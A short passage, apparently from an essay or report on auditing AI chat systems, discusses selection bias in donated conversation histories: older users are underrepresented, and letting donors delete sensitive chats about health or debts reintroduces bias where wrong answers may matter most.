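Donation is voluntary, however, and the people most worried about how a company might use their group membership are probably the least willing to share months of conversations. Zaman and Garimella got only 59 usable histories from people aged 45 or over, the group their model could not identify at all. An auditor can recruit more of them by setting quotas and paying more, and can let donors delete chats before sharing. But deletions bring back some of the same bias, because the chats people most want to hide, such as those about their health or debts, may be the ones where a wrong answer does the most harm.
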